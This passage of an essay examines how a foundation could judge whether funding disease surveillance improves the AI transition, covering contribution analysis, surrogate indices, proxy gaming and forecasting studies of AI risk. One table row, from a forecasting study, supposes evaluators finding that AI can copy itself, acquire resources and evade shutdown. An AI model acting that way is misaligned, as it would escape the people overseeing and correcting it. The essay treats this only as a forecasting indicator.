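The links in the foundation's chain may be connected in the same way. Perhaps everything depends on whether the ten governments are competent. Each link has a 90% chance if they are and a 30% chance if they aren't. If the two cases are equally likely, each link still has a 60% chance on its own, but the chance that all five hold is about 30% instead of 7.8%. Early successes would also be evidence for the later links, because they would suggest that the governments are competent.

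This is plausible for running laboratories and paying for them. It is less plausible for the final benefit, which depends on what the AI crisis is like. If an AI system can do its damage before ministers have time to meet, even ten very competent governments may gain nothing from an alert. A funder who expects early successes to be evidence about the final benefit should be able to explain the connection.

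### When several causes are at work

By the time of an AI crisis, the network would be one influence among many. AI companies might have warned governments directly, and cybersecurity agencies have their own channels. It may be impossible to work out how much credit the foundation should get for a good response, a difficulty evaluators call the problem of attribution.

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed contribution analysis to deal with this problem. An evaluator using it asks whether a programme plausibly made a difference alongside other causes. *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (Mayne, 2001) set out the steps for producing what he called a credible contribution story. According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), he first meant the method as a practical way for managers to get more out of their existing monitoring data.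 Later he offered it as an alternative to experiments for complex programmes.

An evaluator first decides exactly what causal question to answer, then writes out the theory of change, including the assumptions behind each link and the other things that could have produced the result. Next, the evaluator gathers the existing evidence, drafts a causal story and looks for its weakest points. The evaluator then collects new evidence on those points and revises the story, repeating this if it is still weak. The evaluator can infer a contribution if the theory was reasonable, the staff carried out the planned activities, the expected chain of results occurred, and the other influences were either unimportant or included in the story.

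*Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) describes this as a contributory cause. A programme is rarely enough to produce a result by itself, and the result could often have come about without it, but the programme may be a necessary part of a package of causes that together are sufficient. The foundation's network, for example, might produce an early warning only if a law lets officials share information and a company is willing to disclose what its AI system has done.

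Befani and Mayne show how to combine this with process tracing, using an imaginary programme that trains teachers to give girls more support. The girls' test scores improve, but a local garment factory that might have employed many of them may also have closed. The evaluator first applies hoop tests to both explanations. If few teachers received the training, or the girls widely complain about their teachers, the training probably wasn't responsible. If the factory employed few girls, or those who lost their jobs did more housework instead of studying, its closure probably wasn't responsible either.

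In the example, neither explanation has been ruled out, so the evaluator looks for evidence that only the training would produce, such as girls linking their new interest in school to specific changes in the teaching. The evaluator finds that both causes mattered. One part of the training needed extra study time, which the girls had only because the factory had closed. Evidence for one explanation was therefore not evidence against the other. Collier (2019), in *2019 Addendum*, also recognises that rival explanations need not exclude each other.

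The foundation's claim can therefore still be true if cybersecurity agencies also raise the alarm in an AI crisis, but the foundation would have to show that its network supplied something the agencies didn't. Time-stamped messages might show that a government learned of the danger several hours earlier through the network, or that a country without a good cybersecurity agency had no other source.

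Befani and Mayne also argue that a long and detailed chain makes for stronger evidence. This is consistent with the multiplication above, because a long chain is less likely to be true in advance but harder to explain by coincidence once investigators have observed every step. If each of five steps had a 40% chance of happening for some unrelated reason, all five would happen that way only about 1% of the time, again assuming the steps are independent. Befani and Mayne concede that distinctive traces may appear only near the start of a chain, because many other causes could produce the same results further along. The foundation can strengthen its case by predicting more steps, but only for the part of the chain that it can observe.

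The main worry about contribution analysis is that programmes pass it too easily. A commentary published with the summary of Mayne's 2012 brief quotes the evaluator Michael Patton, who fears that the standard is so weak that "a finding of no contribution is extremely unlikely". One of Mayne's conditions for inferring a contribution, reproduced in On Think Tanks' *Contribution analysis by John Mayne* (2010), is that "at least some of the key players" agree with the programme's assumptions. Most organisations could find a few such people among their own staff. Nielsen and Lemire report another evaluator's suspicion that some studies are contribution analysis only in name, and propose quality standards for the method.

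This worry is especially serious for AI-transition claims, because so many things could plausibly affect the transition a little. Contribution analysis is probably still the best available method for judging the network's role after a crisis, but the foundation should commit in advance to reporting "no contribution" if the panel finds no decision that changed. Thorough contribution analysis is also expensive. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced practitioners who could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal issues. If the foundation can afford to examine only one link closely before a crisis, it should probably examine the network's use beyond disease.

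### Too many ways to be right

If that link fails, the staff may think of other ways the grant could help. Some of the epidemiologists it trained might take jobs in agencies that oversee AI. Officials who have worked together on disease might trust each other more in an AI crisis. A region with fewer epidemics might have more time to think about AI. Any of these could be true, but together they make the claim very hard to refute.

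Suppose an advocate lists ten independent pathways and gives each a 10% chance of working, which makes the chance that at least one works 65%. A critic who spends a year proving that one of them is impossible reduces this only to 61%. But if the advocate was slightly too generous throughout and the right figure for each pathway is 3%, the total is only 26%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how small overestimates accumulate like this. It adds that people seldom calculate the total. They just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that there are many ways for it to be true, and nobody notices the overestimates.

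A claim such as "a healthier world will handle AI better" is even harder to test, because it doesn't limit the number of pathways. Whenever one fails a test, a defender can suggest another. This need not be dishonest, since a healthier world might help in dozens of small ways, but it means that no practical set of tests could provide strong evidence against the claim.

The best protection is to list the pathways before any results come in and give each its own probability and condition for failure. A pathway proposed after a failure should count as a new, untested claim. It also helps to look for links that several pathways share. For example, epidemiologists who move to AI agencies will be useful there only if skills learned in disease work apply to AI, and the alert network depends on a similar transfer. If seven of the advocate's ten pathways needed such a transfer and good tests showed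 that it doesn't happen, only three would remain, with a combined chance of 27%.

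## Short-run proxies for a distant outcome

A funder who can't wait for the AI transition to end has to rely on proxies, such as trust between governments or the number of trained staff.

Carl Shulman's *What proxies to use for flow-through effects?* (2013) lists many possible proxies. Flow-through effects are the indirect and later consequences of charitable work, such as the effects over decades of a child surviving malaria. The proxies include total economic output, population, income per head, years of schooling, test scores, healthy life expectancy and scientific output. For peace, Shulman suggested counting nuclear-armed states, wars and military alerts. For quality of government, he suggested measuring how cost-effectively governments spend money and how accurate their forecasts are.

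It isn't clear that more of each proxy would be better. A richer world can more easily afford to deflect an asteroid, but it can also more easily afford anything harmful that has a fixed price. New technology makes people wealthier but also brings dangerous inventions sooner, and Shulman called the net effect ambiguous. One reader replied that only wisdom, peace and good institutions seemed clearly positive. Another complained that GDP depends on whether people pay each other or swap favours.

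Center on Long-Term Risk's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) also favours cooperation, reflection and effective institutions, and leaves out growth and technology. Its example is an altruist in 1800, who would almost certainly have been wrong about which specific issue would matter centuries later, but might have guessed that peace and good institutions would. The example is plausible, but it relies on hindsight and includes no estimate of what promoting peace in 1800 would have achieved.

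Shulman also warned that these measures may stop correlating with other good things if an outside intervention raises them. For example, countries whose pupils do well in tests tend to have faster economic growth, but if a ministry raises scores by drilling pupils on past papers, growth may not follow.

### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a cancer treatment and don't want to wait ten years to see who survives. They measure its effect on tumour size, use data from other patients to learn how tumour size relates to survival, and combine the two to estimate the treatment's effect on survival. Tumour size is then a surrogate, a proxy for survival used on the assumption that the treatment affects survival only through tumour size.

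This assumption is harder to defend for social programmes, which can affect people in many ways at once. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines many early results into a single prediction. The method needs two datasets, neither of which is complete.

| Data | In the programme or not (W) | Background (X) | Early results (S) | Long-run outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
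| Experiment | Known | Known | Known | Not yet known |
| Older records | Not known | Known | Known | Known |

Suppose a school system wants to know whether smaller classes will help more pupils graduate. It has randomly assigned children to small or large classes and has their test scores, but they won't reach graduation age for years. It also has the test scores and graduation records of older pupils.

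The analyst first uses the older records to estimate E[Y | S, X], the average outcome among people with given early results and a given background. The analyst then calculates this prediction, called the surrogate index, for every child in the experiment and uses it in place of the outcome, which hasn't been observed yet. The estimated effect of smaller classes is the average prediction for children in small classes minus the average for children in large ones.

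In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies each short-run effect by a weight and adds the results. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In the older records, each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating, and each extra point in reading with a 0.3 percentage point higher chance. The estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points. The weights come from the older records, so nobody has to decide by intuition how much reading matters compared with maths.

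### What has to be true

The method requires a sound experiment, which random assignment provides, and two stronger assumptions. One is surrogacy, written W ⫫ Y | S, X, where ⫫ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Under this assumption, if you know a child's test scores (S) and background (X), learning which kind of class the child was in (W) would not change your prediction about graduation (Y).

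Surrogacy fails if the programme also works in some way that the early results don't capture. Small classes might teach children to cooperate, for example, which could help them later without affecting their scores. Surrogacy can also fail even if the whole effect passes through the scores. Two children from similar homes might both score 70, one in a small class and one in a large class. The child in the large class reached that score with less help, and may be more diligent. If diligence also helps people graduate, that child is more likely to graduate despite the identical score. Diligence is then a confounder, a hidden cause of both the early result and the later one.

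*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) examines the same problem in online services, where analysts who ignore confounders overestimate long-run effects. In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a change improves the proxy but harms the outcome. The paper gives the example of a change that makes people use a service more at first but leads more of them to abandon it later.

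Comparability means that people with the same background (X) and early results (S) would have the same distribution of outcomes (Y) in both datasets. It is written P ⫫ Y | S, X, where P records which dataset a person belongs to. For example, an advertiser might know from past campaigns that people who click on an advertisement often buy the product. If the new advertisement is clickbait, people will click without being interested in the product, and the old relationship will overestimate purchases. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error.

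Athey and colleagues prove that an analyst can't test the assumptions using the two datasets. Nobody in either dataset has both a known programme status and a known long-run outcome, so every possible pattern in the data is consistent with the assumptions. An analyst can check them only in a case where the long-run outcomes are already known.

### Tests against known answers

In the late 1980s, researchers in California ran a trial of GAIN, a programme to help people on welfare find work. In Riverside, they randomly assigned 4,405 people to have access to it and 1,040 to have none. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to estimate this effect using only the first few quarters of Riverside's data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. The older records they used covered 13,725 people from Alameda, Los Angeles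 and San Diego.

| Quarters of Riverside data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate of nine-year effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The effect was large at first and then faded, so an analyst who assumed that the first year and a half was typical would have expected almost twice the true benefit. The surrogate index came very close to the true benefit using data from the same year and a half. With only three quarters of data, though, it was about a third too low, and an analyst working at the time could not have been sure how many quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of surrogates that have worked in past programmes to guide future analysts.

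Because they had the full data, they could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy looked reasonable after about five quarters, but comparability did not. Among people with the same background and the same first six quarters, the later employment rate was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than elsewhere, a difference too large to put down to chance. The estimate may still have been accurate because this kind of error can affect people in the programme and people outside it equally, so that it cancels out when the two groups are compared.

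The researchers also calculated how large or small the effect on employment could have been without the assumptions. With six quarters of data and no assumption of surrogacy, it could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points. With surrogacy but not comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so in neither case could the researchers have told whether the programme helped.

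Bernard (2020), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, tried the method on two trials in Bogotá, Colombia, that paid poor families to keep teenagers in school. In the San Cristóbal district, some families received $30 every two months, and others received $20 every two months plus $50 at the start of each school year. In the Suba district, the payment was $20 every two months, plus $300 if the student went on to tertiary education, such as university. By 2016, researchers knew which students had enrolled in tertiary education and which had graduated.

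Bernard hid the 2016 results for one district and predicted them from its earlier results, with the other district standing in for the older records. When he used all the early results, every prediction fell within the trial's margin of error, and many were close to the trial's own estimate. When he used only secondary school enrolment from 2006 to 2008, the method predicted almost no effect, far from the trial results. Adding repeated grades and dropping out did not help, and adding secondary school graduation barely did. But the predictions were much better when he used only whether students had entered tertiary education by 2012.

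This is hardly surprising, because enrolment in 2012 is almost the same measure as enrolment in 2016, taken earlier. Bernard concluded that the method worked over about five years but poorly over ten, since the best predictors appear late. He thought people should be sceptical of strong claims about effects 50 or 100 years away. A commenter on his talk added that two of the three payment schemes seemed to have had almost no long-run effect, which made their results easy to predict. The test may have been a little harder than that, because *Medium- and Long-Term Educational Consequences of Alternative Conditional Cash Transfer Designs* (2019), the published study of the trials, reports that making families save part of the money did increase tertiary education.

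### What companies have learned

Online companies have far more experience with this problem than charities, because they run thousands of experiments a year and care about profits long after each one ends. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. From the second month on, it could not distinguish the two estimates of the effect. But choosing whom to target by short-run revenue alone did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

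*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time. At Netflix, for example, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest proxy, an early measurement of the outcome itself.

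Sometimes a change's short-run effect is the opposite of its long-run effect. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and other low-quality material for a random group of users. They were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years. In another experiment, Facebook sent people fewer notifications, and they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. If Facebook had stopped either experiment early, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the long-run effect.

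The experts also warned that a surrogate index works well only for experiments of the same class. An index built from experiments with notifications could be very misleading about changes to how a site ranks posts. They concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, even for a company that only wants to check its proxies. Pandemics differ from AI much more than notifications differ from rankings, so this is discouraging for anyone hoping to use pandemics as a guide to AI.

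Newer methods relax some of the assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden confounders, such as ability, by using two further measurements that reflect the confounder in different ways. For a job training programme, one might be a test score from before the training, which reflects ability but doesn't affect who gets trained or finds work early. The other might be a survey about confidence from after the training, which doesn't affect later earnings once early employment is accounted for. With both, the analyst can estimate how much of the link between early jobs and later earnings is due to ability, and correct for it. On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. It still assumes that the programme affects the long-run outcome only through the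 early results, and it needs older records that include that outcome.

Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, drop surrogacy altogether. They look for past experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new experiment, and predict that its later effects will resemble theirs too. At DoorDash, a delivery company, they drew on 196 experiments and used the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55.

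### Why the method fails for the AI transition

The foundation that wants to pay for disease surveillance in ten countries could carry out the experimental half of this method. It could choose the countries by lottery and measure whether the grant increased the number of trained staff, the competence of health ministries and the trust between officials in different countries. With only ten countries, it could measure these effects roughly.

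The foundation can't supply the other half, an estimate of E[Y | S, X]. That would require records of countries with different levels of trust, competence and expertise, and of how well each came through an AI transition, but no country has been through one. The problem is worse than in California, where researchers had older records and could check whether they were comparable, even if that was doubtful. The newer methods don't help, because they also need cases in which the long-run outcome is known.

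Waiting may not provide the missing records either. If AI causes a global catastrophe, every country will have the same outcome, so nobody will be able to tell which differences between countries mattered. If the transition goes differently in different countries, researchers may eventually have the records, but only after the foundation needed them.

A funder can still combine several measures into a score by choosing weights for them. One point of trust might count as much as ten trained epidemiologists, for instance. The effect on this score is a good description of what the programme has achieved so far, but the weights are the funder's opinion about the AI transition. The funder could ask skilled forecasters for better weights, but would then have to find out whether their forecasts deserved any confidence.

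### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

The foundation can do better by predicting something nearer, such as how well governments will handle AI-assisted cyberattacks over the next three years. There should be enough attacks to compare countries that joined the network with countries that didn't, and to see whether early measures such as trust predicted the results. The Colombian trials and the companies' experience suggest that an early version of the outcome is a better proxy than a more distantly related measure. A government's response to a small AI emergency is probably a better guide to its response to a large one than its GDP is.

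The foundation can also test its proxies on its own data. It can measure trust and competence after one year, use them to predict which countries will do best in an exercise after three, and then check the predictions. If the proxies can't predict results two years ahead within a single programme, the foundation has little reason to trust them about the AI transition. Success would be less informative, because the transition may be very different from an exercise. A government that copes easily with small incidents might even see less need to prepare for a big one.

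Past shocks are another source of data. Researchers could record how competent and trusting countries were before a financial crisis, an epidemic or the arrival of a disruptive technology, and how well each came through it. National preparedness scores already allow something like this for pandemics. The best use of such data would be to copy the California test by learning the relationship from some kinds of shock and using it to predict the results of another. If competence helped countries to a similar degree in banking crises, epidemics and cyberattacks, it would be more reasonable to expect it to help with AI. That would be hard to argue if the relationship disappeared from one kind of shock to the next, because AI is stranger than any of them.

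Competent governments tend to be rich, and rich countries cope better with most things, so researchers would also have to separate the effects of competence from those of wealth. They should choose the shocks before looking at the results.

Evidence from past shocks should leave a funder with a range of estimates. Suppose a programme raises a country's competence score by 5 points, and in past shocks each point went with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of coping well. If AI is like those shocks, the programme improves the country's chances by 2 percentage points. But a more competent state might be better at using AI to suppress its opponents. If the funder thinks the true figure per point could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.6, the programme's effect ranges from −1 to +3 percentage points. To claim that the programme helps at all, the funder needs an argument for excluding the negative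 part of the range, and past shocks can't fully provide one.

### When the proxy becomes a target

A proxy can also stop working because people start trying to improve it. This is Goodhart's law, which Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". His example is a university department that judges research by the number of publications. At first, this may encourage people to finish good papers, but later they flood the journals with variations of the same paper.

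Capacity-building is especially vulnerable because the number of people trained is so easy to count. Suppose past records show that countries with more trained outbreak investigators handled emergencies better. A foundation gives a charity $1 million and judges it by the number of people it trains. The charity could pay for 50 six-month placements at $20,000 each, after which perhaps 60% of the trainees, or 30 people, could help run a response. Or it could put 10,000 people through a one-day online course at $100 each, after which perhaps one in a thousand, or 10 people, could do so. If it chose the course, the charity would report 200 times as many people trained, but only a third as many could help run a response.

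The old records were accurate. Countries that trained many investigators probably also gave them long courses, hired them and built laboratories for them. The online course raises the number of trained investigators without any of this, so the relationship in the records no longer applies. This can happen even if everyone involved is honest and thinks the course is worthwhile. An expert at the companies' workshop described a similar mistake. If people who are active on day 7 also tend to be active on day 60, a team may decide to notify everyone every seven days. That will raise activity on day 7 and may do nothing for day 60.

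Neth discusses a mathematical model of this, in which limited resources must cover several good things and the proxy counts only some of them. Maximising the proxy drives everything else down to its lowest possible level. In one of his examples, two things matter equally and the proxy counts only the first. Someone who starts with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, ends up with about 4.25 units of the first and none of the second, which is worse. But someone who starts with 2 of each, for a total of 4, ends up slightly better off. A target for the number of people trained might similarly help a country with hardly any investigators but harm a programme that already balances numbers and quality sensibly.

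The foundation can partly protect itself by tracking several measures and rewarding only some of them. It might pay the charity according to the number of people trained, but also record how many still work in the field two years later and how quickly their teams respond in unannounced drills. If all three improve, the training is probably working. If the number trained triples but response times don't improve, either the courses are poor or the trainees haven't found jobs where they can use what they learned. The number still working in the field can help show which, because trainees who took good courses but couldn't find such jobs would leave.

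The foundation would lose this information if it averaged the three measures into one score, because a big rise in the number trained could hide a fall in the other two. Agreement between the three is also weaker evidence if they all come from the charity's own surveys.

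## Leading indicators and conditional forecasts

The foundation paying for disease surveillance could track hundreds of leading indicators, but most would hardly change anyone's mind. Forecasting researchers can rank the indicators before the answers are known.

### What makes an early question informative

Suppose the staff think there is a 30% chance that the network will change some government's decision in an AI crisis. They consider tracking whether officials use it, unprompted, during a cyberattack before the end of 2028, which they think is 40% likely. They will raise their estimate to 45% if this happens and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. The average of the two revised estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, has to equal the original estimate (0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%).

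The value of information is the amount of uncertainty the staff can expect to lose by learning the answer. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x), where x is a probability. Entropy is zero when somebody is sure either way, and it reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. The formula is:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

Here p is the probability of the outcome before anyone knows the answer (0.30), and q is the probability that the answer is yes (0.40). The probability of the outcome is p₁ after a yes (0.45) and p₀ after a no (0.20). The staff start with H(0.30), or 0.881 bits of uncertainty, and can expect to end with 0.4 × 0.993 + 0.6 × 0.722, or about 0.830 bits. The value of information is therefore about 0.05 bits, roughly 6% of their initial uncertainty.

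A yes answer would make the staff less certain, because 45% is closer to 50% than 30% is. The question is still worth asking because, on average, a no answer reduces their uncertainty by more than a yes answer increases it.

An unlikely indicator can be less useful than a likelier one, even if it would change the estimate more. Suppose that a government publicly crediting the network with exposing a dangerous AI system would raise the estimate from 30% to 90%. The likelihood ratio would be 21, compared with about 1.9 for the cyberattack. But if this has only a 1% chance of happening by 2028, the staff will almost certainly not see it, and its absence would barely change their estimate. Its value of information is therefore about 0.012 bits, less than a quarter of the cyberattack's.

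The formula leaves out what the staff would do with the answer. If they would renew the grant only at 25% or above, the answer to the cyberattack question would decide the renewal, even though it removes just 6% of their uncertainty.

### Looking for indicators of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied this measure to the question of whether AI will destroy humanity. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people debate the question for eight weeks in 2023. Eleven were worried specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, or by other effective altruists. The other eleven were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters (generalists with an excellent record of predicting events).

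Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median estimate moved only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.12%, although each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started getting from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

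Participants also proposed events that might happen by 2030 and change their minds. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event occurred. For some of the events, the table gives the share of the median participant's uncertainty that learning whether it occurred would remove.

| Will this happen by 2030? | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 2.43% | 0.00% |
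| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to wipe out humanity will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% |

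The invented cyberattack question, which removed 6% of the uncertainty, would have compared very well with the questions in the study. Even each person's own best question removed only 5.3% of the uncertainty for the median worried participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. The question about evaluators was one of the best at bringing the two sides together, but it could be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

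Part of the reason is arithmetic, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it above 1%. The year 2030 is also a long way from 2100. Several surprises together might move people far more than any one of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists this combined effect as an open question, because the researchers did not ask how the events were related.

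Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable, since peers whose judgement you trust would presumably have a reason for changing theirs, but the question doesn't identify that reason. The foundation could ask whether experts will come to see pandemic agencies as important for AI, and the question might score well on informativeness without testing whether those agencies improve the AI transition.

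In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named an event, at least 10% likely, that would raise the estimate a lot. They then imagined that this event had happened and named another for a later date. A conditional tree is a diagram of such a sequence, with a probability on each branch. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, then about twenty minutes on each question in a shortlist.

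The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and meet an ineffectual response. It reduced the superforecasters' uncertainty by an average of 6.3%. The second most informative, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions from existing forecasting sites reduced uncertainty by only 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

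This ranking is fragile because it rests on only eight forecasters. Much of the score for the question about shutting people out came from one person's strong opinion, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it. The first round of filtering was also unreliable. The researchers had included one question picked at random from the bottom half of the list, and the experts later ranked it second among those due by 2030.

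The foundation could still copy the method with little effort by asking a few people who doubt the network what they would need to see by 2028 to change their minds. Each doubter has to supply only p, q and p₁, because p₀ follows from them. Interviewing a doubter is likely to produce a harder question than another staff meeting would.

### Checking which questions move opinion

People in these studies were predicting how they would change their minds, and they may be wrong. In *CruxBench*, published in September 2026, Dai, Piao and colleagues measured how far opinion moved. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. For each question, eight language models read up to ten news articles and proposed a smaller question, or "crux", that events would settle within a set 30-day window. Another model then looked up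 the answer and when it became known. The researchers compared the average price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after.

Only one answer to a question comes true, so nobody can observe both p₁ and p₀. The researchers therefore score each price movement by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, p′ log₂ (p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂ ((1 − p′)/(1 − p)), where p is the price before and p′ the price after. In the foundation's example, a move from 30% to 45% scores 0.072 bits and a move from 30% to 20% scores 0.037. Weighted by their chances of happening, the two scores average 0.051, which equals the value of information. A model's average score over many questions therefore estimates how informative its questions are, although a single score does not.

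Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.014 and GPT-5.4 with 0.013. Picking a random moment in the window would have scored 0.007, and the other five models did not do significantly better than that. Picking the moment when the price moved most, with hindsight, would have scored 0.129, though no forecaster could match this. Models released since then would probably do better, because scores in the study correlated strongly with general ability.

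Small differences in wording had a large effect on scores. One market was about whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of the year. Claude's question was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while the question from another model, DeepSeek, was whether they would arrest and charge one. The police arrested two people on October 25 and the price moved sharply, so Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders had already taken the arrests into account, and DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits. Similarly, if the foundation waits for an official review of how its network performed in a cyberattack, most of the information may already be public.

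The researchers also gave the answers to other AI models and checked whether their forecasts improved. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Answers to Claude's questions improved the score from 0.198 to 0.176, but answers to GPT-5.4's helped much less. Many of the GPT-5.4 questions that coincided with big price movements were about announcements and stated intentions, which traders can react to strongly even when they are little help in predicting the outcome. This is a good reason for the foundation to track budgets and laws rather than ministers' promises.

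Prices also move for unrelated reasons, and a market needs many traders. A market on whether the AI transition will go well would attract few, since they might wait years for their money and might not live to receive it. The method suits nearer outcomes, such as whether a government will pass a particular law.

AI has at least made such indicators easier to follow. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and look up the answers months later. They estimate that the agents got about 95% of the answers right. Breaking questions into smaller ones also improved an AI forecaster's Brier score slightly, from 0.141 to 0.132.

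### A forecast is not an effect

An indicator can predict an outcome without causing it. A falling barometer is a good indicator of a storm, but holding the needle in place wouldn't prevent one. When the indicator is the existence of a programme, the forecast is easily mistaken for an estimate of what the programme achieves.

Accurate conditional forecasts can differ even when the condition has no effect on the outcome. Suppose half of all countries have competent governments, which have an 80% chance of setting up an alert network and a 60% chance of handling an AI crisis well. For other governments, both figures are 20%. Suppose also that the network makes no difference to how well a country handles the crisis. Competent governments then make up 80% of countries with a network and 20% of those without one. The share that handle the crisis well is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%, or 52%, among countries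 with a network, and 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%, or 28%, among those without one. Forecasts of 52% and 28% would therefore be accurate, even though the difference of 24 percentage points is due entirely to government competence.

In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight warns that conditional prediction markets have the same problems as observational studies. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* distinguishes what happens in worlds where someone takes an action from what would happen if you took it. The distinction matters most to supporters of futarchy, a proposal to let betting markets choose policies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a case in which a society run this way makes the wrong decision, and *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the same objection even to markets with perfect conditional probabilities.

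It is easy to mistake the difference between two conditional forecasts for a causal effect, as the Forecasting Research Institute's question about war shows. The median worried participant would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40% if two major powers went to war, but at only about 19% if they didn't. A peace organisation might wrongly conclude that making such a war one percentage point less likely would cut the risk from AI by 0.01 × 21, or about 0.2 percentage points, which would be an extraordinary achievement.

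But Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants were estimating how dangerous the world would be if they learned that a war had broken out, rather than the effect of the war itself. A war might be a symptom of a race to build advanced AI, in which case preventing it would leave the race, and perhaps most of the danger, in place. Participants also spent no more than about ten minutes on this question. Their answers are a reason to study the link between war and AI risk, but grant applications shouldn't use the 0.2-point figure.

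The error can also make good work look harmful. The same researchers point out that governments may pass strict AI regulations because AI has become alarming. A forecaster could therefore expect more danger in a world with the regulations and still think the regulations help. Forecasts about pandemic agencies may have the same problem if the countries that expand them are the ones most afraid of an attack.

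### Forecasts that come closer to an effect

The surest remedy is to award the money at random. If twenty countries apply to join the network and the foundation can afford ten, it can draw lots. Before the draw, forecasters estimate how likely each country is to pass the power-grid exercise if it wins and if it loses. Winning a random draw isn't evidence of a country's competence, so the difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of the grant's effect. If the forecasts average 65% with the grant and 40% without it, the forecasters expect the grant to raise the average chance of passing by 25 percentage points.

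The foundation should then run the exercise in all twenty countries. It can check only one of the two forecasts for each country, but with ten winners and ten losers it can check forecasts of both kinds and compare the predicted effect with the real one. If the forecasters do well, the foundation has some reason to listen to them about effects it hasn't measured.

Many funders would not want to fund a weak applicant because of a lottery. They could choose most grants on merit, decide one in ten by lottery, and ask forecasters what would happen if a given grant were decided by lottery. But most of the forecasts would never be scored, so forecasters would have less reason to work hard on them.

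A decision can also be arbitrary without being random, as when a country narrowly wins or misses a grant. If a panel scores applicants out of 100 and the money runs out at 70, forecasts about countries near 70 come closer to measuring the grant's effect, provided the panel hasn't raised a favourite's score to get it funded. These forecasts are a weaker guide to the effect on countries that score 95, which might have built good laboratories anyway.

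If the foundation must choose on merit, it can give forecasters all its information, including what the staff have heard informally, just before it decides. The choice of a country will then tell forecasters little they didn't already know, whereas they would otherwise treat it as a sign of quality. This depends on the staff sharing everything they know, and people often can't explain their hunches.

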